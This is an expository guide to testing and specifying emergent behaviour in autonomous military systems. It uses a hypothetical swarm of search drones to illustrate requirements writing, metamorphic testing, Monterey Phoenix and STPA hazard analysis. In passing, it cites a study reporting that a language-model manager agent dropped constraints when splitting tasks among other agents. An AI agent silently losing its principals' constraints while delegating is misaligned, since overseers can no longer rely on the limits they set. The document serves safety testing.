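# Testing and Evaluating Emergent Behaviour in Autonomous Military Systems

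## What emergent behaviour is and why ordinary testing misses it

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that no part shows alone. It arises from interactions among the parts, or between the parts and their surroundings. A motorway traffic jam, for example, moves backwards along the road while every car in it moves forwards. Emergent behaviour matters to military testers because armed forces are buying systems whose machines react to one another with few people in between. These include drone swarms (many autonomous vehicles that coordinate mainly through local rules and messages), mixed teams of people and machines, and groups of language-model agents (large language models with tools, memory and a goal).

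*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a roadmap for testers from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, defines emergence as effects that arise from interacting parts and that no individual part has alone. It warns against using "emergent" to mean "unexpected" or "undesirable". For example, a self-driving car that cannot tell a road from a field might take a shortcut through the corn. This may surprise developers who overlooked fields, but it is not emergence, because anyone who looked at the car's own properties could have predicted it. The roadmap also advises testers to ask how much impact an emergent behaviour has, because knowing only whether it exists is not useful.

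Suppose twenty unarmed search drones are looking for a missing patrol in hill country. Each drone runs its own software, exchanges short radio messages with the drones near it, and follows a few rules. It heads for the nearest ground that no drone has reported as searched, and keeps its distance from its neighbours. When its camera detects something warm, it shares the sighting, and nearby drones come over for a second look. It gives way to any drone crossing its path from the right. No controller assigns search areas and no drone has an overall plan, yet the twenty drones divide the ground among themselves, which a single drone following the same rules could not do.

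### Three cases that testers treat differently

Porter and colleagues classify emergent behaviour by whether anyone expected it and whether anyone wants it, because what a tester has to do depends on both.

An intended emergent effect is a group-level result that the designers want, such as the drones spreading out to cover the hills. The tester's job is to confirm that it occurs. The tester knows which effect to look for, so they can decide before the first flight what to measure and what result counts as a pass.

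Unintended emergent behaviour is group-level behaviour that nobody planned. Suppose one drone's camera picks up a sun-warmed rock. Three neighbouring drones come to check, and each reports the rock as a new sighting. Those reports draw in more drones, until half the swarm is circling the rock and a corner of the search area goes unvisited. Every drone is working properly and following its rules. Testers cannot set a pass mark for this behaviour in advance, because nobody has thought of it yet. Their job is to look for such behaviour and help the developers make it rarer.

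Unintended behaviour can also be harmless or even useful. Porter and colleagues accept that useful surprises happen but describe them as rare and hard to achieve, and consider searching for them a poor use of test resources.

Expected undesirable behaviour is unwanted behaviour that people know about before fielding a system but have not removed. In a deep valley the drones' radio messages do not get through, so drones on either side search the same ground twice. The developers know this, but a stronger radio would weigh too much, so the problem has to be managed in use through the concept of operations, the document that sets out who will use a system, how, where and within what limits. Porter and colleagues also ask testers to assess whether the procedures in that document reduce the effect on operations.

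Behaviour can move from one case to another. Once testers have seen the swarm circle a rock, that behaviour is no longer unexpected. The developers then either change the sighting rule or manage the clustering as a known problem, like the valley problem.

For Porter and colleagues, this kind of testing aims to confirm that expected, desirable emergent behaviour works and to make unexpected, undesirable behaviour less probable. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the main challenge as demonstrating that wanted emergent behaviour is reliable and that unwanted emergent behaviour is unlikely. It cites a 2020 literature review by Wojton, Porter and Dennis, *Test & Evaluation of AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, for this point.

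The two halves need different kinds of evidence. Repeated trials can show that the drones reliably cover the hills, because everyone agrees on what to count. It is harder to show that unwanted behaviour is unlikely, because some of it has not been identified yet, and a trial record with no unwanted behaviour is evidence only about the conditions tested. Each programme also has to set its own numerical thresholds for "reliable" and "unlikely".

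### Simple, weak and strong emergence

Systems engineers also classify emergence by how predictable it is. *Verification and Validation of Behavior Models using Lightweight Formal Methods* (Giammarco, 2017), a briefing from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives three classes drawn from earlier textbooks.

Simple emergence follows from the properties and relationships of the elements in an orderly, non-complex system. Giammarco's example is a model of an order-processing system. Two of its possible histories end properly, with the order delivered or cancelled. In a third, the order hangs in a waiting state after a cancellation. All three count as simple emergence, two positive and one negative. An engineer with a full description of the parts and enough patience could work out all three outcomes in advance.

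Weak emergence is emergent behaviour that the designers of a complex system want or at least allow. The drones' division of the hills is an example. The designers know what kind of result to expect, but they cannot tell from the rules how evenly the drones will spread in a crosswind or how long the spreading will take. They can predict these only by running a simulation or flying the swarm.

Strong emergence is behaviour that nobody predicts before it first appears in simulation, testing or operations. Giammarco's example comes from a 2016 master's thesis by Michael Revill, who modelled drones on a search-and-track mission. In one of the generated histories, a drone reaches the fuel level at which it must return to base, then finds a new target and starts tracking it. The Giammarco briefing classes this as strong positive emergence if the drone gets home safely with the extra tracking done,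 and as strong negative emergence if it has to make an emergency landing or crashes. In this scheme, once engineers have detected the behaviour, they can start to predict what further states it might lead to, and then to control it.

The scheme is useful but a little untidy. Simple and weak emergence differ in how complex the system is, while weak and strong differ in whether anybody saw the behaviour coming. The double search in the valley, which is complex, expected and unwanted, fits only if "allowed" stretches to cover "put up with". The labels also depend on the date. Revill's fuel problem was strong emergence before the model ran and an ordinary known hazard afterwards. (Philosophers often use "strong emergence" for something else, properties that nobody could deduce from the parts even in principle. Nothing in the engineering usage requires that.)

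The fuel case is also hard to reconcile with the cornfield test. If the tracking software simply lacks an exception for low fuel, testers could reproduce the fault with one drone, a nearly empty tank and a new target, and Porter and colleagues would presumably call it an oversight. The disagreement matters in practice because careful testing of a single vehicle could catch a drone that tracks targets on an empty tank, but not half a swarm circling a rock.

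### The stages of testing

Richard and colleagues separate three activities that people often run together. Testing generates data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions. Evaluation applies judgement to those data against stated criteria. The decision to field the system then weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule, and it usually belongs to an authority outside the test organisation. (For certain weapons that select and engage targets, US policy adds a senior-level review.)

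Armed forces commonly divide testing in two. Developmental testing takes place while engineers design and build the system, to find faults and check the specification. Operational testing has typical users use the system in realistic conditions, to judge whether it can do its mission. The US Army long gave the two jobs to separate commands, one testing systems still in development and the other gathering data on how effective, suitable and supportable a system was when a unit used it on a mission (Ferreira, Medvidović and colleagues, 2010, *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation*).

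Both kinds of testing refer to an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work and testers have shown that it does. For one search drone, the envelope includes wind, temperature, altitude and battery charge. For the swarm, it also includes how many drones are in the air, how far apart they fly, how long a message takes to pass between them, and how many sightings come in at once. The group's behaviour depends on these additional conditions, but a programme that defines its envelope vehicle by vehicle will leave them out.

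The order of testing also causes trouble. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the traditional American sequence of early science and technology work, vendor testing, developmental testing, operational testing and follow-on testing. Each is a discrete stage that mainly serves the next milestone decision. In that sequence, the 20 drones might not fly together until near the end. If the rock problem first appears in the operational test, the developers have to reopen a design that everyone else regards as finished.

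The Department of Defense wants to replace the sequence with a continuum in which testing starts with the earliest prototypes and continues after fielding. It concedes that testers would find it difficult to deliver results fast enough to be useful without making their conclusions less credible.

### Why results for the parts do not add up

Some properties of a group follow from those of its members. Twenty drones weigh 20 times as much as one, and if batteries fail independently, the failure rate of one battery gives a good estimate for the fleet. Staged testing treats behaviour the same way. Testers check each part in turn and expect the results to predict how the assembled system will behave.

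Richard and colleagues explain that test evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only so far as the test article, the conditions, the sampled points and the measures match the real operation. A drone flying alone over an empty range is a poor match, because the conditions of the real operation include 19 other drones.

Porter and colleagues describe one simple mechanism, in which System A's choices create situations that never came up while developers were training System B, so B behaves oddly. The two systems need not exchange messages or even register each other's existence. A only has to change the environment in which B operates. For example, when a drone leaves its patch of hillside, a neighbouring drone's software suddenly detects twice as much unsearched ground nearby.

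An obvious fix is to test the drones in pairs. A group of n drones contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so twenty drones form 190 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, which is about 26 times as many pairs for five times as many drones. At one hour per trial, testing each of the 4,950 pairs once, in one set of conditions, would take about 206 days of flying around the clock.

Because the drones are identical, one pair can represent the hardware of all 190 pairs, but it is much less representative of their situations. An hour into a search, two drones have different charge left, have covered different ground and have received different messages.

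Testing every pair of drones would still not be enough. Suppose each drone gives way to any drone on its right. If two drones fly towards the same point on crossing paths, the one with the other on its right waits while the other passes. But if three drones approach the point from directions spaced equally around a circle, each has another on its right, so all three hover until something else intervenes. Any two of them would have passed the test, so the stall appears only when all three fly together. Among 20 drones there are 1,140 possible groups of three, and 1,048,555 possible groups of two or more.

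Porter and colleagues reach the same conclusion about pairs for two reasons. Some effects need three or more systems at once, as the stall does. Emergence can also cascade, as it does around the rock, when odd behaviour between two systems changes what a third one does, which then affects others. They offer this as a prediction, without experimental results, and the stall shows only that such effects can happen, not how often they do.

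The Giammarco briefing, however, relies on the small scope hypothesis, that most flaws in a model show up in small counterexamples. The stall fits this well, since a tester needs only three drones to find it. If swarms in general behave that way, trials with a handful of vehicles will catch a good deal. But the hypothesis is about models and doesn't cover every flaw. The behaviour around the rock would easily go unnoticed in a small trial. With four drones in the air, three of them taking a second look might seem like good teamwork, and the harm appears only when there is a large area to neglect.

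People used to make up for this weakness in testing. Formal tests rarely bring together all the systems that will meet on a battlefield. Porter and colleagues consider this reasonable for ordinary systems, because a full joint exercise for each one would be far too expensive and was not necessary. Testers checked that each system worked on its own, and the services trained their people to fight jointly. Those people, whom Porter and colleagues call the "lubricant" between systems, dealt with whatever did not fit. If 20 human pilots were over the warm rock, one of them would soon say on the radio that four aircraft were there already. Aircraft without pilots will not share that information unless somebody has written the software to do it.

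The same difficulty exists inside a single vehicle, whose behaviour also comes from interactions among its subsystems. A new module that connects to only one other component may still alter everything downstream. Software engineers deal with such changes through regression testing, repeating old tests after an update to check that nothing has broken. Porter and colleagues see no clear way to do this robustly, cheaply and quickly for autonomous systems. A drone that passed a test last month may therefore behave differently after an update.

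Testing the parts is still useful. A drone that cannot hold its height alone will not hold it in a group, and a fault costs less to find on one aircraft than on 20. But it is a mistake to assume that the group will work because each part passed its tests. Reid and colleagues, quoted by Richard and colleagues, wrote of language-model agents in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

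### From systems of systems to the 2025 guidebooks

Concern about emergent behaviour predates the current wave of AI. Around 2010 it was part of the study of systems of systems, in which independent, useful systems join into a larger one that can do what none of them can do alone. The US forces were rapidly expanding their use of unmanned aircraft. Ferreira and colleagues report that flight hours, excluding the Army's small Raven drones, rose from nearly 165,000 in fiscal 2006 to more than 258,000 in 2007. Test methods had not kept up. By their account, traditional programmes examined a system's interactions with others only at a very basic level, by checking the interactions that people already expected. A test that confirms two drones exchange sightings correctly, for example, cannot show how 20 drones would respond to an incorrect one.

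In August 2009 the same researchers held a workshop at Fort Hood, Texas, with people from the Army, Navy and Air Force who developed and tested unmanned systems. Participants named 14 key challenges in testing. One was the potential for unintended consequences, with "undesirable emergent behavior" in brackets. Others included tight budgets, airspace restrictions, inexperienced testers and too much data. The list shows what practitioners worried about, but it gives no estimate of how often such behaviour occurred.

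Ferreira and colleagues also noticed that emergence is hard to anticipate because contractors and users know different things. The contractor understands the system best, including the ways it can fail, but may know little about the environment in which a unit will use it. The users know the environment but not the design, so both groups can miss an interaction between the system and its environment.

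By 2020, emergence was one of the six challenges around which Porter and colleagues organised their roadmap. They argued that the American military does not test jointly even though its doctrine is joint. They recommended giving someone central responsibility for testing emergent behaviour and holding a regular joint exercise to bring different autonomous systems and people together.

The US guidebooks followed five years later. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and the volume on autonomous systems in September. The second volume's chapter on challenges opens by listing emergent behaviour, along with perception, learning and teaming, among the features that make autonomous systems hard to test. Earlier in the volume, the department argues that traditional buying procedures assume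 a system stays the same once it is in service and needs no more testing, whereas an autonomous system may show emergent behaviour as its environment changes. It concludes that testing must include making sure this behaviour is beneficial, and that programmes need the money and structure to continue testing after fielding.

That is a firm commitment, but it comes with less detail. The chapter goes on to cover 13 specific challenges, from data to ethics to interoperability, and none of them is titled emergent behaviour. Case studies on swarms are due in a future expansion. In its executive summary, the Department of Defense admits a more basic problem, which is that the requirements and concepts of operations testers receive are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. The 20 drones might, for example, be required to "search the area efficiently as a team", which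 gives a tester nothing to measure.

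## Writing requirements for the behaviour of the whole group

To turn "search the area efficiently as a team" into a usable requirement, engineers have to specify what testers will measure, over what period, in which conditions and with how many drones out of action, and what result counts as a pass.

### Too narrow, too broad or untestable

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of a robot arm that has to avoid the objects around it while picking up a tool. Engineers who lack experience with autonomy often specify this badly in one of two ways. Some specify so much that the designer has nothing left to decide, and their rules contain contradictions and loopholes. For example, a rule against touching objects conflicts with the need to grasp the tool, and a list of objects to avoid cannot cover everything that might turn up. Others strike out each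 statement about behaviour as untestable, until only a general goal remains and the designer cannot tell what the arm needs to do.

A requirement that the search drones fly parallel lanes 60 metres apart would be too narrow. It would prevent the swarm from deciding how to divide the ground, and it does not specify what should happen when a drone drops out and leaves its lane empty.

The department blames uncertainty for much of this. Engineers cannot know in advance every situation the system will meet, and behaviour that is right in one may be wrong in another. Concepts of operations also leave a lot unstated, because their writers could rely on human operators to infer it.

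The department advises programmes to specify what the system should do, and to specify how only when the method matters. Programmes should state which decisions belong to the machine, ask for the minimum capability the mission needs, record the assumed operating conditions, and check the requirements for conflicts. The department also wants people who have tested autonomous behaviour to help write the requirements, since stakeholders often assume, without noticing, that a machine must do a task the way people do. It accepts that some goals will be hard to quantify.

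*Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems* (Middleton, 2021) uses the example of an unmanned vehicle that screens a column of crewed ones. A requirement to keep its assigned position for 95% of manoeuvres leaves "position" undefined, so Middleton instead requires the vehicle to stay 400 to 800 metres to the side of the nearest friendly vehicle and 600 to 1,200 metres ahead of or behind it. It must also start and stop within ten seconds of that vehicle and report when it is out of position. Middleton rejects the percentage of time in position as a measure because it does not show how far the vehicle strayed or why. A continuous record of the actual spacing, alongside the vehicle's own estimate of it, lets testers distinguish a navigation error from a sensible detour.

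This works for one unmanned vehicle but can fail if a programme buys two and counts both as friendly vehicles. If the two are each other's nearest neighbours, 600 metres apart sideways and 900 metres lengthwise, both can satisfy the spacing and timing rules by staying still while the column drives away.

### AERoS and its thresholds

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) calls for ways to specify the properties of a swarm as a whole. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a six-stage process for specifying and assuring a swarm's emergent behaviour, adapted from safety guidance for machine learning. The paper's example is a civilian swarm of robots that stores and delivers jackets in a public cloakroom.

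1. Scoping. The team describes the robots, their surroundings and the result it expects from the group. It identifies hazards, such as robots blocking a critical route, and derives safety requirements for the whole swarm.
2. Safety requirements. The team puts numbers on those requirements and checks them through expert review and simulation.
3. Data. The team decides which surroundings and faults the tests must include, how often to repeat them, and what each measurement means. A box counts as delivered, for example, only when all four of its feet are in the delivery zone and no robot is touching it.
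4. Design. Engineers choose rules for the individual robots and test whether the group behaviour they want results.
5. Verification. Testers check that behaviour against the safety requirements, using a method that suits each one. A faulty wheel is hard to model mathematically, so they might use simulation or real robots for that, and a probabilistic model for how long robots stand still.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the software on real robots, log the differences they expect between tests and everyday use, and test again in realistic surroundings with a way to shut down the whole swarm.

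The team returns to an earlier stage whenever a problem appears. Each stage supplies part of an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about the system to the evidence for them.

The safety requirements come in four types. Performance requirements limit collisions, adaptability requirements require the robots to keep moving, and human-safety requirements govern speed and distance around people. Environmental requirements set the conditions in which all the others must hold, such as a dry floor that slopes by no more than 20 degrees. For the first three types, the researchers distinguish operation without faults, operation with faults, and the worst case. Some of their thresholds follow.

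| What testers count | Period | Faults | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions faster than 0.5 m/s | One day | None | Fewer than 1 |
| Collisions faster than 0.5 m/s | One day | Unspecified faults | Fewer than 2 |
| Increase in such collisions | One day | 10% of robots cannot communicate | Under 0.1% |
| Robots stationary outside the delivery site (no movement for over 10 seconds) | Any moment | None stated | Under 10% |
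| Increase in stationary robots | Any moment | Half the wheel motors fail on 50% of robots | Under 10% |
| Approaches within 2 m of a person, whole swarm | 1,000 seconds | None | Fewer than 10 |
| Approaches within 2 m of a person, whole swarm | 1,000 seconds | Unspecified faults | Fewer than 20 |

These requirements are examples. One safety engineer reviewed them, and the team checked all but one in a simulated laboratory four metres square. Some would be hard to use as written. If the swarm normally has no fast collisions, a single one is an infinite percentage increase, so it breaks the 0.1% limit while satisfying the limit of fewer than two a day. Treating the 0.1% limit as a limit on the average rate does not help much, because testers would need to record about a million independent collisions to measure the rate that precisely. At less than one collision a day, that would take over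 2,700 years.

The effect of a percentage limit also depends on the size of the group. With 20 robots, "under 10%" allows one to stand still, but with five it allows none. The researchers also list a looser limit of "under 20%", which still allows none in a group of five because one robot is exactly 20% of the group.

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much of the same team, used five robots. One requirement was that no robot should enter a marked zone in front of the fire exit at any time. In five 200-second trials with real robots, at least one robot was in the zone for 73 seconds on average, compared with 46 seconds in the more realistic of two simulators. The failure is not surprising, because the robots were wandering at random, but the requirement was precise enough to make the failure clear. The trials also showed that "at any time"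 is hard to check, because the tracking cameras could lose a robot when it went under a carrier. The longest gap in the data for one robot was 22.8 seconds.

Requirements for a military swarm can take the same form as these, with a count for the whole group, a period, a fault condition and a threshold. The numbers do not carry over, and the fault conditions need the most work. Losing communications on 10% of the robots is a reasonable fault to plan for in a cloakroom, where there is no enemy, but a jammer could cut off all 20 drones at once. IDA, the Institute for Defense Analyses, warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. A requirement that allows for "two failed drones" should therefore cover two neighbours that fail together as well as two random losses. Engineers also cannot assume that a swarm will perform well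 despite such losses. In the simulated foraging tasks of *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), motor and sensor failures greatly reduced performance for some combinations of behaviour, environment and swarm size.

Engineers can also set thresholds according to the severity of each hazard. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, borrow severity classes from civil aviation for a search-and-rescue swarm that is so far only a design. They allow fewer than one collision involving several drones per billion hours, one uncontrolled crash of a single drone per ten million hours, and one failure to detect the search target per thousand hours. They class a missed target as "minor", although it could be serious for a missing patrol. Requirements should also state whether "hour" means an hour of flight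 by the whole swarm or by one drone. Twenty drones flying for an hour accumulate 20 drone-hours, so the same crash limit allows the swarm 20 times as many crashes if engineers apply it to each drone.

### When every drone meets its goal and the swarm does not

A group requirement still has to become instructions for individual machines, and Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, locate the trouble in that step. Let G be the specification for the whole group, and let L₁ to Lₙ be the local specifications that designers give to the n agents. Unwanted emergence is any behaviour for which

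L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ … ∧ Lₙ is true, but G is false,

where ∧ means "and". Every agent has done what its designers asked of it, and the group has still failed.

Altmann and colleagues argue that designers usually approximate G twice. Designers first split G into local goals, which capture it imperfectly because each agent has only local information, and because designers can simulate the result of many agents acting together but cannot work backwards from a desired result to the right individual actions. They then program or train each agent, and the resulting behaviour usually meets the agent's local goal only most of the time. This second problem occurs in all software, but only groups require the goal to be split.

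The researchers demonstrate this with two agents on a small grid. An agent loses one point for every step and gains 50 for reaching a target. Some agents plan a route over the grid, while others learn by trial and error. The researchers prepare each agent separately, so neither takes the other into account, as if they came from different suppliers.

In one grid, the agents have to collect five coins in as few steps as possible. One agent starts equally far from two coins. If it heads for the coin nearer to the other agent, it arrives too late, then follows the other agent from coin to coin for the whole run and collects nothing. In the second grid, the agents have to swap rooms through a single doorway. They start at equal distances from it, arrive together and block each other until the run ends after 30 steps.

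Altmann and colleagues then adjusted the local goals. For the planners, they made the cost of a step depend on its position in the grid, which broke the ties. They gave the learning agents a longer estimated distance to any coin with another agent in the way, and at the doorway an extra target that sent one of them on a short detour. Across 20 random coin layouts, 15 of which had produced the chase, these changes saved at least four steps on average. At the doorway, both learning agents now reached their targets in an average of 13 steps, and the planners in 16.8. (Training had succeeded in only six of ten attempts for the doorway.)

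The chasing pair collected all the coins, so they would have passed a test whose only requirement was "collect every coin". The researchers could see the waste only because they also counted steps.

Two agents on a grid are much simpler than 20 drones over hills, and the researchers devised their repairs after seeing what went wrong. The repairs also assume that the designers know G accurately. Adjusting rewards by hand may not scale well either. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes it as notoriously brittle for groups, especially when designers have several objectives. But the basic mechanism also occurs outside grids. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports that when a manager agent built on a language model divided a task among other agents, constraints that it left out of the sub-tasks tended to disappear.

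For each group requirement, engineers can therefore ask whether the swarm could break it even if every drone obeyed its own rules. Modelling the interactions sometimes reveals requirements that nobody had thought to write. Writing G in a notation that software can check directly also helps. In *STL-GO*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed a logic that counts an agent's neighbours over time. It can express, for instance, the requirement that at least one other drone must always be able to sense or communicate with a given drone. *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025) includes a rule that an isolated drone must regain contact within one second. A program can check such a rule unambiguously, but the check does not show whether one second is a sensible limit in difficult terrain such as a deep valley.

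### Judging behaviour that nobody specified

Even careful requirements will not mention everything a swarm does. An oracle is the rule or judge that testers use to decide whether behaviour is acceptable. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022) explains that testers face the oracle problem when they have no oracle or cannot feasibly apply one. This problem is severe for swarms because two good searches of the same hills can follow quite different routes. Similarly, the correctness of language-model agents often depends on a distribution of acceptable answers, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026).

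Fixed limits are the simplest partial solution. A limit on how many drones may gather in one place would catch the swarm around the warm rock even if nobody had foreseen that failure. It would also raise an alarm when several drones gather over the real patrol, and it would miss any bad behaviour that stays within the limit.

Experts can recognise problems that no limit covers, and they can consider the mission's purpose. But they are slow, they disagree, and they cannot watch thousands of simulated flights. They can also misread what they see, as they might with the first few drones around the rock.

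Testers who compare a result with a reference don't need to know the right answer. In metamorphic testing, they change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then compare the two results. Adigun and colleagues flew two simulated drones along separate, clear paths of 100 metres and back. Each drone should have taken about as long in both directions, and the researchers allowed a difference of three seconds. In one run, a drone was slow to register a waypoint and the times differed by about seven seconds. The researchers blamed an overloaded system, raised the allowance to ten seconds and saw no more failures. They may well have been right, but if testers loosen a tolerance after every failure, the test will eventually stop detecting real faults.

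For the search swarm, testers could add a 21st drone and check that the search does not take longer on average. If it does, something is wrong, even if nobody knows how long a search should take. However, the comparison may not reveal a fault that affects both runs equally, such as half the swarm circling the rock whether there are 20 drones or 21.

Testers still have to judge whether an automatically detected pattern is desirable. *Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition* (2024) uses data compression to distinguish coordinated from uncoordinated movement in recorded tracks, but ten drones can be well coordinated while circling a rock to no purpose.

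The methods work best together. Software can apply fixed limits to every run, and testers can make comparisons wherever simulation takes little compute. Experts can then review the runs that either method flags, plus a random sample of the rest in case both methods missed something.

### Three requirements for the 20 drones

The numbers below are invented. A real programme would derive them from how soon a commander needs the hills searched and how long a missing patrol can wait.

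For the intended effect, spreading out to cover the hills:

> The swarm shall search at least 95% of a 20-square-kilometre area within 45 minutes and leave no unsearched patch larger than 0.1 square kilometres. It shall meet both limits in at least 90% of searches. These requirements apply in terrain where the drones can exchange messages, in winds of up to 10 metres a second, and with up to two of the 20 drones lost at any point.

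The limit on patches is necessary because 5% of the area is one square kilometre, so without the limit the swarm could neglect one corner completely and still pass. The requirement lets the drones divide the ground in any way.

For unintended behaviour, the requirement limits some of the forms that trouble might take:

> Until the swarm has searched the area, no more than four drones shall stay within 150 metres of one point for longer than two minutes, and no drone shall go longer than five minutes without searching new ground. These limits do not apply at the launch site or to drones returning to base.

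The limit exempts the launch site because a swarm waiting to take off would otherwise breach it. The requirement covers the drones crowding around the rock, the three drones that hover while giving way to one another, and a drone that trails uselessly behind its neighbour. After a breach, a developer, a tester and an experienced search-and-rescue user review the recording to decide whether it was a fault, since the drones may have found the patrol. Harmful behaviour would not breach these limits if the drones stayed busy and well spread out.

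For the expected undesirable behaviour, searching the same ground twice in a deep valley:

> Where terrain blocks messages between drones, the swarm shall search no more than 15% of the area more than once, not counting second looks at sightings, and shall meet the same coverage limits within 55 minutes. The operator's display shall show within 30 seconds that a drone is out of contact.

This allows the fault but limits its effect, and the display gives the operator a chance to respond. The opening words of the coverage requirement exclude the valley because otherwise the same search would have two time limits, 45 and 55 minutes, and testers would not know which to use.

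## Analysing interactions before anything is built

The three requirements for the search swarm cover problems that were already known. Engineers can look for other problems before any drone flies, when they can fix them by editing a document instead of recalling twenty aircraft. They can generate every combination of events and read through the results, trace how a single command could go wrong, or use software to check a formal model of the drones' rules.

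### Generating every combination of events

Monterey Phoenix is a modelling language and tool developed within the US Navy. An engineer describes, separately for each actor, the events it can take part in. The actors include the drones, the people and the surroundings. The language has two basic relations between events: one event can come before another, and one event can contain others, as "search" contains "detect an object". The engineer then adds the interactions between actors as constraints. For example, a drone cannot detect an object until one appears in the surroundings. The tool generates every history that the constraints allow, up to a limit, called the scope, on how many times anything in the model can repeat.

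A simplified version of the low-fuel case from Giammarco's 2017 briefing shows how this exposes a problem. Between launch and landing, a drone can find and track a target (T) or reach the fuel level at which it must go home (R), in any order. At scope 1 there are three histories: neither event, T alone, or R alone. Scope 2 adds TT, TR, RT and RR.

RR is impossible because a drone reaches that fuel level only once in a flight, so the engineer adds a constraint that removes it. TR is the flight everybody expected. In RT, the drone runs low on fuel, then finds a new target and starts to track it. Nobody meant the model to include that sequence, but the engineer did not forbid it, and the programmer who writes the drone's software could easily make the same omission.

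Unless the engineer has written a check for RT, the tool presents it like any other history. A person has to notice it and decide what the drone should do instead. Giammarco draws three alternative requirements from the case:

- The drone tracks only targets that it found before it ran low on fuel.
- The drone asks the operator for permission before it tracks a new target.
- The drone sends the operator the target's last known location and continues home.

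The choice matters a lot if the target is a missing patrol. Under the first rule alone, the drone could fly home without reporting the people below it. The second rule lets the operator give up a drone to keep the patrol in view. It needs a time limit, because a drone in a deep valley might use its last fuel waiting for an answer. The third rule seems best for the search swarm, but it sets off another interaction, because nearby drones will come over for a second look and some may be low on fuel too.

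The method also works for interactions between people. In another of Giammarco's cases, a first responder gives an unconscious patient a drug for treating overdoses without knowing that somebody has already given it. This led to a requirement that any bystander who gives the drug put a band on the patient's wrist showing the dose and time.

The order in which engineers add constraints affects what they find. In one model described by Giammarco (2018), the tool generated 224 scenarios at scope 3 without interaction constraints and six with them. She advises relaxing control over the interactions first and restricting it afterwards. An engineer who starts with the expected interactions will exclude most of the unexpected scenarios before anyone has read them. Giammarco (2022) similarly argues in *Acquisition Decision Support with Monterey Phoenix* that methods biased towards known and wanted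 behaviour regularly underestimate the number of possibilities.

But a person has to review the results, and their number grows quickly with the number of drones. With RR removed, each drone has six possible histories at scope 2. Two drones that do not affect each other have 36 combinations, and twenty have about 3.7 quadrillion. Treating the twenty drones as interchangeable reduces the total to 53,130, which is still a lot for a person to review. In practice, engineers model two or three drones and rely on the small scope hypothesis.

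A model of events also leaves out much of the physical detail. It could include a history in which three drones report the same warm rock as three sightings, but without distances and search times it could not show how much ground they leave unsearched. Its histories can contain a warm rock only if the engineer includes warm rocks in the modelled surroundings.

### Tracing how a command can go wrong

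System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with what people could lose and works back to the commands that could cause the loss. It treats safety as a control problem, so analysts can use it to find hazards even when every part of a system works. The Department of Defense recommends STPA in its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems and divides it into four steps.

Suppose the developers propose a "dismiss" command to stop drones from crowding around warm rocks. The operator selects a sighting, the drones leave it, and the whole swarm ignores anything warm within 50 metres of that spot until the operator cancels the command. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) analyses a similar arrangement, in which an operator approves or denies plans that software has made for several aircraft.

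The analysts first state the losses and the hazards, which are system conditions that could lead to a loss. The loss here is that the patrol comes to harm because nobody finds it in time. One hazard is that the swarm leaves ground unsearched, and another is that it passes over the patrol without following up. Each hazard also gives a design constraint, such as "the swarm must follow up every sighting of the patrol".

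In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The operator sends commands to the drones and receives positions, sightings and pictures. The software on each drone controls its motors and camera. The diagram also needs arrows between the drones, because when one drone reports a sighting, others fly to it. Without these arrows, the analysts would miss the interaction that caused the crowding.

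In the third step, they go through four ways in which a command can be unsafe.

| How the command is unsafe | Example for "dismiss" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The operator does not give it | A warm rock stays on the list of sightings, and half the swarm keeps circling it | Unsearched ground |
| The operator gives it | The warm object is the patrol | Patrol passed over |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator dismisses a sighting before the second drone's picture arrives | Patrol passed over |
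| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The command is still in force when the patrol sits down to rest beside the rock | Patrol passed over |

In the fourth step, they work out how each of these could happen. After a morning of dismissing rocks, an operator might stop looking closely at the pictures and dismiss the patrol too. Several drones may also report the same object from slightly different positions, so the operator could judge one sighting by the picture of another.

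The command can fail even if the operator uses it correctly. Five drones in a deep valley might not receive it, and would keep reporting the rock when they regained contact. If one of them reported the rock 60 metres from its true position, that report would fall outside the 50-metre circle and bring the other drones back.

These scenarios lead to three design changes. Drones should pass on dismissals along with sightings, the display should group reports that may refer to one object, and a dismissal should expire after a set time. The developers can make all three before they write any code for the command.

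STPA has worked on a real military test programme. The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas in which experts used it to analyse an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The programme had already completed its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the experts found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. For instance, some handovers between human and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a human may itself have been unsafe.

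That is good evidence that standard reviews leave gaps, but it does not show how many issues STPA missed. The department warns that the quality of results can vary widely with the analysts' expertise. STPA also does not directly produce probabilities or severities. It can identify crowding around a rock as a hazard, but not whether to expect five drones there or fifteen.

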